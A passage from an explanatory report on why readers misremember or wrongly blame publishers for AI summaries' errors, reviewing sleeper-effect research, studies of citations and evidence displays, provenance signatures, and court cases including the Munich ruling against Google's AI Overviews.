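Zindulka and colleagues expect sources to be harder to remember in some cases when people use AI summaries or search, though they did not test either. In an ordinary web search, people open pages that look different from one another, and those differences can later help them remember where they read something. An assistant puts material from many publishers into the same chat window. Someone who reads about a hospital closure in ChatGPT's answer may have only a small link to the BBC to remember the source by, rather than the look of the BBC's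 page.

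## Whether the effect of a warning fades with time

In the experiments by Bell and colleagues, people soon forgot most advertising labels, but they did not come to believe the advertisements more. In some other experiments, belief returned after a warning, mainly when people had read a persuasive text carefully and learned only afterwards that they should doubt it, or when they saw a false headline again without its warning. An AI label is a milder warning and usually appears with the text, so belief is less likely to return in this way.

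### From army films to 17 experiments

During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues studied US soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. They compared the soldiers' opinions with those of others who had not seen it, and found a larger difference after nine weeks than after five days. They called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, trace the research that followed.

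Hovland's team first suspected that people distrust a message because of who sent it and later forget the sender. In 1951 Hovland and Weiss gave people articles on subjects such as atomic submarines and antihistamines, and attributed each article to a trustworthy or an untrustworthy source. The trustworthy sources persuaded people more at first. Over time, agreement with their articles fell, while agreement with the untrustworthy sources' articles stayed level or rose slightly. But people could still name the untrustworthy sources, so simple forgetting could not explain the result.

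Later experiments often failed to find the effect. In a 1973 review, Capon and Hulbert concluded that it was so unreliable that researchers would do better to assume it did not exist. Others objected that many experiments could not have detected it. A warning has to cancel much of a message's influence at the start, or there is little for the message to regain later.

An experiment that Gruder and colleagues published in 1978 illustrates the objection. They gave people persuasive messages followed by a disclaimer. The disclaimer almost completely cancelled the initial effect of a message about the four-day working week, and agreement with that message later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. People given a message about traffic rules agreed with it noticeably more than a control group did, despite the disclaimer, and their agreement did not rise later.

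In 1988 Pratkanis and colleagues reported 17 experiments in which they placed a warning before or after a message. Agreement with the message rose over time mostly when the warning came after it. In the last experiment, agreement with a message against a four-day week rose by 0.23 to 0.30 standard deviations when the warning came after the message, and hardly changed when the warning came first. But several of the other experiments that put the warning after the message found almost no rise.

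### A rise in belief or a narrower gap

Psychologists call a reason to doubt a message, such as a warning or an untrusted source, a *discounting cue*. They distinguish two forms of the sleeper effect. In the *absolute* effect, people who saw a discounting cue believe the message more later than they did at first. In the *relative* effect, the gap in belief between them and people who saw a trusted source narrows, which can happen without anyone's belief rising. The table gives an invented example of each, with belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

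| Effect | Group | Soon after reading | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Never read the claim | 30 | 30 |
| Absolute | Read it with a warning | 32 | 42 |
| Relative | Read it under a trusted name | 60 | 46 |
| Relative | Read it with a warning | 40 | 40 |

The group that never read the claim is necessary because opinions can change for other reasons, such as news coverage. Its starting level also matters because, if the warned readers had begun at 22 and risen to 30, they would only have recovered from an initial reaction against the claim.

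In the relative example, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6 because the trusted name loses its influence. The ratings that Bell and colleagues collected show this kind of narrowing, which means that the choice of source matters less over time but doesn't mean that anyone has become more misled. Only the absolute effect would leave a reader more convinced by a false summary than they were on the day they read it.

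### Why a warning might lose its force

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The first is that people forget the discounting cue. An iPhone owner might remember reading that Luke Littler won the darts title but forget that Apple's software wrote the line.

The second explanation is that people remember the cue but stop connecting it with the message. The same owner could say, if asked, that Apple summarises alerts, but not think of it when darts comes up. Hovland and Weiss moved to this explanation after finding that people still remembered the untrustworthy sources. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, the sleeper effect disappeared when the researchers reminded people of the source before asking their opinion again. The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can show for certain whether a memory is gone or only difficult to recall.

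Pratkanis and colleagues proposed the third explanation, that the message and the cue both lose influence but the cue loses it faster. They treated the two as opposing messages. The one people read first tends to keep its influence longer, which would explain why the effect of a warning placed after the text fades sooner than the effect of the text.

Suppose a chatbot's answer raises belief in a claim by 20 points and a later warning lowers it by 20, cancelling the increase. If the answer retains 60% of its effect after a month and the warning retains 20%, belief will be 8 points higher than before the answer (0.6 × 20 − 0.2 × 20).

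If an AI label that lowers belief by only 4 points replaces the warning, the combined effect starts at 16 points and falls to (0.6 × 20) − (0.2 × 4), or 11.2. The label loses most of its influence, but belief still falls because the answer's effect shrinks by 8 points and the label's by only 3.2. A weak label can therefore fade without causing an absolute sleeper effect.

### What the combined experiments show

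Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. The original researchers had measured opinions a second time an average of about 18 days after people received the message.

| Group | Average change in agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Read the message with a trusted source or similar cue | −0.21 |
| Read the message without a cue | −0.11 |
| Read the message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
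| Did not read the message | +0.08 |

Agreement rose slightly among people who saw a discounting cue, but it rose by the same amount among people who had read nothing, so the average result is a relative sleeper effect. But individual results varied a good deal, and Kumkale and Albarracín found an absolute effect when several conditions were all met.

Warned readers' agreement with the message rose over time only when the message was persuasive by itself and the warning had cancelled most of its initial influence. The rise was larger when their agreement started closer to that of people who had read nothing. Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, since a group that happens to score low at first will tend to score higher the next time.

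The cue also had to come after the message, and people had to have read the message with some care. The studies rarely measured care directly, so the researchers inferred it from signs such as whether people had read the message more than once or already knew the topic well.

| Sign of careful reading | Change when the cue came first | Change when the cue came last |
|---|---|---|
| Message presented once | 0.00 | +0.11 |
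| Message repeated | −0.06 | +0.24 |
| Little or moderate knowledge of the topic | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| High knowledge of the topic | +0.02 | +0.25 |

The rise was similar, at 0.26 standard deviations, when the cue came last and the topic affected readers personally. That is about a third of a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25. When the cue came first, none of the changes was significant.

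One experiment in the analysis influenced attention more directly. In 1988 Mazursky and Schul gave people an advertisement for a new car, followed by a disclaimer. Agreement later rose by 0.59 standard deviations among people who had been told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments, but it did not rise among people without these instructions.

The type of cue also seemed to matter. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer but by only 0.02 when it was an untrusted source. Much of this difference could come from timing, because the disclaimers always followed the message and most of the untrusted sources came before it. When an untrusted source came after the message, agreement rose by 0.09, which was not significant.

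Forgetting the cue probably plays some part. In the 11 data sets with figures on recall, agreement rose more where fewer people remembered the cue. That is a small basis for a conclusion, and most of the research is also limited, because the typical experiment had only 27 people in the group with the discounting cue and nearly all the participants were students.

### Before, beside or after the text

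These conditions fit some uses of generated text better than others. The messages in the experiments averaged about 500 words and usually contained several arguments. Unlike a one-line alert, a chatbot's answer about a political dispute is similar to these messages, and the person who asked for it probably read it with some care. Someone who barely noticed the Mangione line is less likely to show a sleeper effect than someone who thought about it.

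An AI label is also a weak cue. Gallegos and colleagues found that one did not significantly reduce persuasion, so there was almost no lost persuasion to regain over time. In their first experiment with misleading images, however, Wittenberg and colleagues found no significant difference in belief between an "AI-Generated" label and a "False" label, which lowered belief by 0.23 standard deviations.

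According to the combined experiments, a label shown before the text, such as a byline naming an AI, carries little risk of a rebound. Readers know the source while they form an opinion.

A label beside the text, like "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", is harder to classify. The nearest evidence comes from Hovland and Weiss, who printed the source on the same page as the article. Agreement with the articles from untrustworthy sources later rose by 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations across their four topics. None of these increases was significant on its own, and the figures can't establish an absolute effect because they include no comparison with people who had read nothing. Much may depend on what a reader notices first. A line at the foot of a long article works more like a late warning, and so does Google's notice behind "See more".

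Belief is most at risk of rising again when the warning is a later correction. Someone might read a persuasive answer from a chatbot, accept it, and learn the next day that it was false. The correction is a strong cue and comes last, the combination that produced a rise in belief in the experiments. Corrections are still worth giving, because on all three explanations belief can climb back only towards the level it would have had without the correction, which leaves the reader no worse off.

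Naming a source late can also fail altogether. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, studied why people keep relying on retracted information. They gave 435 people in the UK an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in a river. In it, one reporter accused a drug company of dumping toxic waste, and another later said there was no evidence for this.

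The researchers described each reporter either as a journalist who had shared accurate information in the past or as a blogger who had shared something wrong or misleading. Half the participants read each description just before the reporter's statement. The others read it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about the situation.

About 45 minutes later, the participants who had read the descriptions early still blamed the company more if a journalist rather than a blogger had accused it, and less if a journalist had withdrawn the accusation. Among those who had read the descriptions late, neither description had a detectable effect on blame. Yet these participants also rated the journalists as more credible than the bloggers, so they had not rejected the descriptions.

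Hey and colleagues think that people form an understanding of an event as they read and do not revise it when they learn more about a source. Consistent with this, participants who did not yet know who had made the accusation accepted it about as readily as those who knew it came from a journalist. If readers treat unlabelled AI text the same way, they will trust it as they would a reliable source, and a later label may not undo that trust.

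The experiment did not measure belief right after the late descriptions, so it does not show a rebound. The descriptions may have had a brief effect that disappeared, or no effect. The nine questions also encouraged participants to settle on an interpretation, but an iPhone owner who notices the label a second later does not have time to do that. Long found that late disclosure of AI use can lower credibility when people learn of it, so people do not always ignore late information, but its effect may not last.

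### Fake-news warnings two weeks later

The effect of a warning shown before a text does not always last either. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, showed Americans 15 headlines made to look like social media posts. Twelve were true, and the researchers had invented the other three. One group had to click through a warning that covered each false headline, another saw the warning in a box below it, and a third read, after rating the headline, that it was "entirely made up and false". Two weeks later, 418 people rated most of the headlines again, including all the false ones, without warnings.

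The warnings worked well at first. On a five-point accuracy scale, people who had clicked through a warning rated false headlines that suited their politics 1.28 points lower than people who had not yet seen one did. For false headlines that went against their politics, the difference was 0.73 points. The warning also removed most of the political bias, reducing the gap in favor of false headlines that suited people's politics from 0.63 points to 0.08.

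After two weeks, people again found the false headlines moderately believable, and the political gap had returned to about half a point. The early warning did slightly better than the box below the headline, but not significantly better than the correction on the next page. When participants judged each headline true or false at the end, they accepted an average of 1.36 of the three false ones as true, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

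This seems to contradict the finding that early warnings do not lead to a rebound. But the early cues in the older experiments were nearly all untrusted sources, which may have had less effect on belief to begin with. Directly stating that a headline is false lowers belief a lot, so belief has more room to rise when people no longer think of the warning.

Grady and colleagues also found that, among people who had seen the early warning, those who better remembered seeing a false headline two weeks earlier believed it more. They may have remembered the headline but not the warning, though this is a guess because the researchers did not ask about memory for the warning. One in five participants said they had come across at least one of the invented stories outside the study, which was impossible, and their belief rose more than that of other participants.

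The study had no group that saw the false headlines and never received a warning, so it cannot show whether the warnings still had some effect after two weeks, only that their timing no longer mattered much. The warnings did not visibly lower the ratings of true headlines, which stayed steady over the two weeks.

### Belief from repetition

Participants in that study saw the false headlines twice, and repetition alone can make a statement seem truer (the *illusory truth effect*). One explanation, similar to the sleeper effect, is that people forget where they first read a statement and, when it later feels familiar, assume they know it from somewhere reliable. If so, the illusory truth effect should grow as memory of the source fades.

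Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested how the effect of repetition on belief changes over time. They showed people in the UK a series of trivia statements, half of them false, and asked them to sort the statements by topic. The participants then rated some of these statements, along with new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They rated different statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. The analysis included 567 people.

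| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The illusory truth effect shrank over time instead of growing, which counts against source forgetting as its main explanation. The result is weaker evidence about warnings, because Henderson and colleagues gave participants no reason to distrust the statements, so there was no discounting cue to forget. They also did not design the study to distinguish between possible explanations.

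If repetition adds only 0.14 to 0.27 points on a longer scale after one to four weeks, familiarity alone probably did not bring back most of the belief in the false headlines in the fake-news study. The missing warning is a more likely reason. Repetition could increase belief more when a false AI summary reappears within a day, for instance if a friend forwards it the same evening.

### When a trusted name outlasts a weak claim

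The sleeper effect usually concerns a strong message from a source people distrust. A dubious AI summary under a publisher's name is closer to a weak message from a source they trust. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, found that such messages can also become more persuasive with time.

In the first experiment, 215 students read two advertisements for an invented party in a student election, one describing its policies and the other its candidates. Some students read about strong policies, such as better pay for work-study jobs, and inexperienced candidates. The others read about weak policies, such as a camera showing students the queue at the registrar's office, and experienced candidates.

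The students rated the idea of voting for the party and then answered questions about either its policies or its candidates. About 45 minutes later they rated the idea again. In a second experiment, 74 students read one of the two advertisements twice and underlined its key words, which directed their attention before the first rating. The table gives the average change between the two ratings on a scale from −5 to +5.

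| Experiment and material | Attention on the policies | Attention on the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First: weak policies, credible candidates | −0.26 | +0.40 |
| First: strong policies, less credible candidates | +0.55 | −0.53 |
| Second: weak policies, credible candidates | −0.46 | +0.50 |
| Second: strong policies, less credible candidates | +0.72 | +0.04 |

Support rose when students had focused on whatever was good about the party. In the second experiment, students who had studied the candidates later remembered about two of the four facts about them, while those who had studied the policies remembered fewer than one of those facts. Albarracín and colleagues conclude that people form their later opinion from whichever part they remember best. When the policies and candidates were both good or both bad, what students focused on made little difference and their opinions stayed the same.

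These two experiments are an imperfect model of how readers judge a news source. The students were judging whether to vote for the candidates, so the candidates' experience was itself a reason to support the party, whereas the BBC's reputation is only indirect evidence that Littler won a match.

In a third experiment, students in Turkey read three weak arguments for joining the European Union, including one about labels on fish products, from a professor with relevant expertise. Among those who had first rated the professor's expertise and trustworthiness, support for membership rose by 0.44 points over the next week. It barely changed among students who read the same text without rating the professor, or among those who read nothing. Answering the two rating questions was enough to produce the rise, though it was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

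For this to happen with an AI summary, a reader would have to find the claim weak at first but pay attention to the publisher's name, and later remember the name better than the reason for doubt. A reader might find the line about a "Brazilian" Rafael Nadal odd, but later remember mainly that BBC Sport had reported something about him. A design that makes readers think about the source without helping them check the claim could increase this risk.

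Bell and colleagues found the opposite. Claims from their trusted institute lost credibility within minutes. Their participants saw dozens of claims, each with only a short label, while Albarracín's participants read a description of the source and thought about it. A BBC icon is as brief as one of Bell's labels, but readers already know a good deal about the BBC, so it is unclear which result applies to the icon.

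How much people read about a source may also affect how long a warning's effect lasts. When Albarracín and colleagues reanalyzed the older experiments, agreement with discounted messages had risen by 0.13 standard deviations if the description of the source was brief, but had not risen if it was long. An AI label is only three or four words long, although iPhone owners see it often.

### What is still unknown about AI labels

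Researchers do not appear to have tested whether the effect of labeling a text as AI-generated lasts for days or weeks. The relevant label experiments measured belief in a single session, and the experiments with longer delays used other kinds of warning.

Research on images and video gives some indication of what a delayed test might find. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a news article with either a real photo or an AI-generated one, and labelled some of the images. Participants were poor at recalling afterwards where the photo had come from, and many thought even the real one was synthetic. The labels did little to correct these mistakes, and if people do not take in a label, it has no effect that could fade with time.

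Even a prominent warning can leave much of a false message's influence in place from the start. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found that fake videos of people appearing to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing influenced viewers despite a warning beforehand. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a modest effect from a warning that filled the screen for at least five seconds before the video. In one experiment, the warning worked better when the person shown was highly credible. If the same is true of text, a warning might help most under a trusted name, and readers would also lose most there if the warning's effect faded.

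Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers may also react more strongly to AI labels if AI systems begin to use more personal appeals. The labels would then raise more doubt, which could fade with time.

A direct test would compare people who read a text with an AI label, people who read it without one, and people who did not read it. Researchers would measure belief immediately and again some weeks later. If the label's initial effect were 0.14 standard deviations, as Wittenberg and colleagues found with images, the test would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one rating per person. At least that many in each group would have to return for the second measurement to show whether the effect had disappeared.

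## Remedies other than a label

A label leaves the false sentence on the screen, usually with the publisher's name still beside it. A product can instead show readers the source's own text, or its developer can stop the model from attaching a name to a claim the source never made. A publisher can digitally sign its articles so that software recognises them, or take the company responsible to court.

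### Links that few readers open

Citation links already let readers check an answer, but readers seldom use them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked about one answer in ten, though 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least once. Hovering over a citation counted as a check, so the share who read a source was probably lower.

When people checked an answer's citations, they also tended to trust that answer less. Ding and colleagues expected this pattern, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's work, which suggests that trusting someone involves monitoring them less. The pattern does not establish that checking made people more sceptical, because they chose when to check, and someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look. To learn whether checking changes belief, researchers would have to choose at random which readers open the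 source.

If readers follow links only when they already doubt the text, links help least when an error sounds like something the publisher would write. A reader who finds nothing odd in "Luke Littler wins title" has no reason to tap through to the BBC.

### Evidence on the same screen

Readers look at evidence more often when one click opens it beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a language model's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The model labeled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents in the same window, then either use the model's verdict or ask for more research.

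Sixty-four percent of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that the researchers cite, where the evidence was behind links to other sites, people clicked between 10% and 28% of the time. Some of the difference must come from the task. These participants were paid to assess verdicts and had up to five minutes for each, whereas a chatbot user usually just wants an answer.

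Participants could tell correct verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. They used 73% of the correct verdicts, but also 36% of the wrong ones, even though the evidence was one click away. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the documents made. Explanations from the model seem to have discouraged reading. 83% of people who got no explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who got a written one.

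Warren, Sun and colleagues removed the names of the sources so that familiar ones would not sway participants. Some participants found it hard to trust the documents fully without the names and tried to work out the source from the format, the language or the use of statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen did not show where the numbers came from. Removing publishers' names would therefore not stop readers from judging evidence by its apparent source.

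### Passages or explanations

The kind of evidence matters as much as how easily readers can reach it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 Americans AI-generated answers to questions about three research articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers false. A third of the participants checked the answers against the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The rest saw a second AI's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

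| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| True answers accepted (calculated) | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| False answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

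The last two rows suggest that the explanations did harm, although the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. These rows follow from the rows above them if exactly 30% of the answers were false. Let *t* be the share of true answers that people accepted and *f* the share of false ones. The share accepted overall is 0.7*t* + 0.3*f*, and the share judged correctly is 0.7*t* + 0.3(1 − *f*). Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.6*f* − 0.3, which is 0.057 for the explanation group, so *f* is about 0.60.

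People who read explanations accepted nearly every answer. Most of the answers were true, so their overall accuracy hid how badly they did on the false ones. Irons and colleagues confirmed that this group was significantly worse at spotting errors than either of the others. The paragraphs made people slightly more suspicious than the full article did, but both groups accepted true answers at a rate about 65 percentage points higher than false ones. The difference was 39 points for people who read explanations.

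The test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had instructed the second AI to justify every answer, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. A second AI that was free to disagree would probably mislead fewer people. The researchers also excluded participants who hardly opened the supporting material, so the results describe only the minority of readers who look at it.

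Lists and summaries were harder to judge, and readers judged them significantly more accurately with the full article than with the explanation. For short facts, such as a location, the three kinds of support worked about equally well. A news summary is closer to the harder kind, since one paragraph may confirm part of it but leave out an important qualification.

### A closer look at fifteen readers

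Kambhamettu and colleagues designed layered citations, which show readers passages first and let them continue to the full document. In their study, 15 graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A doctoral student who did not know which tool they had used rated the overall quality of the rewritten claims, which averaged 4.00 with the layered citations and 2.87 with the chatbot. The averages for faithfulness to the evidence were almost the same as these for each tool.

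The students also remembered the evidence better, correctly saying whether a piece of evidence had appeared in their sources 51% of the time after using the layered citations and 17% after using the chatbot. The comparison favours the new tool, because the researchers chose the test items from its list of evidence. They also didn't ask which paper the evidence came from. Remembering evidence better may help readers reject a false claim later without helping them remember who made it.

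The prototype was too slow for a real search engine, and the researchers found some of the papers by hand. The prototype also used only sources that the original answer had cited, so it could not find a better source that the assistant had missed.

Evidence displays might also reduce misplaced blame. A reader who sees the BBC's sentence about a semi-final next to the model's sentence about a title can tell which of them made the mistake. However, none of these three experiments measured blame, and an AI-written explanation could increase misplaced blame by putting a second generated text beside the publisher's name.

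### Changing what the model writes

Developers can also prevent some errors, most simply by having quotations copied exactly. A program can search the cited page for the words between the quotation marks and reject any that do not match. Because this check only compares words, it is more dependable than asking another model whether a paraphrase is fair. It would have caught Perplexity's change of "funny" to "loving" in the tribute to Liam Payne, but it would miss a genuine quotation that was credited to the wrong speaker or taken out of context.

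Paraphrases need a different safeguard, which is to separate what the source reported from what the model concluded. An assistant could write that the BBC reported Littler's semi-final win, then add as its own conclusion that he had reached the final. If the conclusion is wrong, the reader can see that the error is not the BBC's. This works only if the model keeps track of where each statement came from, which it fails to do when it merges two speakers.

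The third option is to withhold the publisher's name. If the cited page does not support a sentence, the product can remove the citation, and preferably the sentence too. Removing only the citation protects the publisher but leaves the reader with the same false claim and one fewer way to check it.

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims with citations, and 110 of them lack support, the share that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in Google's AI Overviews. A hypothetical checking program catches 90% of these but wrongly rejects 5% of the 890 supported claims. It therefore removes the publisher's name from 99 unsupported claims and about 45 supported ones. Of the roughly 856 claims that keep a name, 11 lack support, or 1.3% instead of 11%. Publishers lose about one deserved citation for every two undeserved ones, which some might resent because they also want readers to reach their sites.

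AI companies' published rules for their models support these measures in principle. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should by default not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Under the constitution, Claude should handle sources and check facts as an exemplary journalist would when it helps a journalist.

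A model that knowingly invented a BBC quotation would break both sets of rules. But most of the errors in the broadcasters' tests look like mistakes, and a rule against deception does little to stop a model from misreading a page. The rules also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a product built around a model can still add the wrong link to the finished text.

One advantage of withholding a name, compared with every remedy that adds something to the screen, is that readers cannot later recall a BBC icon they never saw. They might still guess that a claim came from the BBC, but they could base that guess only on its plausibility. Researchers do not appear to have tested how any of these measures affects belief, blame or memory.

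### What a digital signature proves

Publishers can mark their own work in a way that software can verify. The best-known method is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations that the BBC helped to found. It attaches a signed record to a photo, video or other file. The process has four main steps:

1. The publisher's software runs the file through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing even one character or pixel produces a different hash.
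2. The software writes a record that contains the hash and statements about the file, such as who made it, when, and with which tools.
3. The publisher signs the record with a secret key. A certificate from an organisation that verifies identities links the matching public key to the publisher.
4. The reader's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then uses the public key to check the signature.

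If both checks succeed, the file has not changed since someone with the BBC's secret key signed it. This is strong evidence of where the file came from, but it is not evidence that its contents are true. The signature would still be valid if the BBC signed an article containing a mistake.

If the BBC signs its report that Littler has won his semi-final, and a phone summarizes the report as "Luke Littler wins title", the summary is a new text with a different hash that the BBC has not signed. The original article is unchanged and still passes every check. The BBC's signature does not authenticate the summary, but it also does not prevent the phone from showing the summary under the BBC's icon.

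Apple could sign the summary. The C2PA standard allows a record to list earlier files as ingredients, so Apple's record could name the BBC's article. Software could then confirm that Apple signed the summary and declared the article as its source, but not that the summary was faithful to the article, because no hash can measure whether two different sentences mean the same thing.

The most useful application of signatures would be for phones to show a publisher's icon only above text that the publisher had signed, and Apple's icon above everything else. This would give the BBC most of the control it has asked for, without anyone having to judge whether each summary was accurate. Publishers would have to sign their alerts, and the signatures would do little unless Apple also changed its design.

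For readers, a signature shown as a small symbol is just another label, which they may overlook or forget. The signed record is also easily lost, because people share screenshots, and a screenshot of the Mangione alert contains only an image of the words and icon. Readers cannot conclude that an article is fake because it lacks a record, as long as most genuine articles have none. Signatures are more useful to a publisher after an error, because it can use them to prove what it sent and show that the error arose later.

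### The Munich ruling

Courts can settle who is legally responsible for a false summary even when readers are unsure. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims in its AI Overviews about two related publishing companies. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considered the court's theory of liability unusual.

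In January 2026, someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. The Overview began, in translation, "Yes", and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam and advised customers what to do. Google's model had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

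The first source the Overview cited was a law firm's article warning about one of those other companies, and the article did not mention the publishers. The Overview therefore harmed the publishers by accusing them of fraud and the law firm by implying that it had made the accusation, but only the publishers sued.

Google argued that the links showed that the Overview drew on other people's content, and that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it. It also relied on decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that limited search companies' liability for suggested search terms in 2013 and for search results in 2018. Under those decisions, a search company generally has to act only after someone reports a violation to it, and for search results the violation must also be obvious.

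The Munich court rejected these arguments for several reasons:

- **The words were Google's.** The Overview did not just list pages. It answered the question in its own words and with its own structure, and only Google could influence the system that produced it.
- **Some claims appeared in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies.
- **Google could have checked.** A search engine cannot investigate every page it lists, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages it had used.
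- **The victims had nobody else to sue.** The owners of the cited pages had never made the false statements.

Under the last reason in this ruling, a source does not become legally responsible for a statement merely because an AI system cites it. The BBC and Ipsos survey found that some readers do hold the source responsible, but this does not affect who must stop the statement's publication.

The court also refused to treat links as a defence. It compared the Overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline even if the article inside corrects the impression, because some people read only the front page. The Overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link. The court relied on legal reasoning rather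 than experiments, but the low rates of link checking fit its view well.

A clearer warning might weaken the part of the argument about unreliability. It would not affect the finding that the false claims were Google's own, so an AI label would probably not have changed the outcome for Google here.

### How far the ruling goes

The decision is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. Under the rule the court applied, the publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault, and the case was not about compensation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) notes that the publishers lost on two claims. One concerned a statement that appeared in neither Overview. The other concerned an alleged link to a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to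 require Google to prove it true.

The court also left open whether Google must check an Overview before anyone complains. It did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process their email and directed them to an online form. A similar Overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the ruling the text had changed, and some later versions warned users not to confuse the publishers with the dubious company. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not formally promised to prevent this from happening again.

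Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate and that Overviews reflect information already on the web. It also repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). On 12 June it announced an appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow" (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026).

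In its defence, Google showed the court customer reviews that complained about unwanted payment reminders, undelivered subscriptions and poor service from the publishers. The court replied that the reviews were unverified and did not describe the subscription traps alleged in the Overview. Still, a company that is liable for every sentence may decide to show no Overview when a user asks whether a business is a scam. Users would then lose accurate warnings as well as false ones. Google argued at the hearing that liability could make AI in search impossible, but the court found that it had not supported this claim.

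Other courts may disagree. In September 2025 a court in Frankfurt accepted in principle that a false Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false, PPC Land reported.

The Munich court also did not decide what would happen if a publisher complained about words that an AI system had falsely attributed to it. The false alert was about Mangione, and the BBC was only its apparent author. The Swedish broadcaster SVT's position is closer to that of the Munich publishers, because Gemini made a false claim about SVT itself when it said that SVT had criticised Viktor Orbán. A lawyer could argue that any invented BBC report is likewise a false statement about what the BBC has done.

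### Publishers' names as trademarks

American publishers have tried a more direct remedy, US trademark law, which prohibits using a name in a way likely to confuse people about who produced or approved a product. A publisher can therefore object when its name appears on invented text, even if the text harms nobody else.

More than a dozen publishers sued the AI company Cohere in New York in February 2025 (*Advance Local Media v. Cohere*), accusing it of copying their articles and presenting invented ones under their names. According to their complaint, Cohere's model produced an article under the Guardian's name about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, and mixed in details of a mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada. Cohere called the lawsuit frivolous. In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the trademark claims. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts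 are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish that Cohere had confused anyone.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster similarly alleged in September 2025 that Perplexity shows their names beside invented text and incomplete copies of their work, which readers may take to be complete.

AI companies have a reasonable general defence against trademark claims, because anyone may use a trademark to refer truthfully to its owner. Citation would be impossible otherwise. "According to Britannica" is a fair use of the name if Britannica's page supports the sentence, but the defence is much weaker if the page contains no such claim.

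Experiments on attribution displays could serve as evidence in trademark cases, which depend on what people are likely to think. A survey could show people an AI answer with Britannica's name beside it and ask who wrote or approved the text. The results may differ depending on whether the text appears in a chatbot's answer or a notification.

### Permission and its limits

A licence can settle some of these matters without going to court. Publishers could license their articles on the condition that the AI company quotes them exactly, shows the publisher's name in a fixed format and corrects errors within a day. Companies that sign would then have a contractual reason to build the checks described above, but the licence would not bind any others.

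Neither a licence nor a lawsuit changes what a reader sees when an error appears. The Munich injunction came four months after the searches, and nobody can find the people who read the false Overviews to tell them about the errors. Some may still believe that the publishers run a scam, and a few may remember a law firm as the source. Legal pressure can protect later readers if it makes companies check their summaries before showing them.
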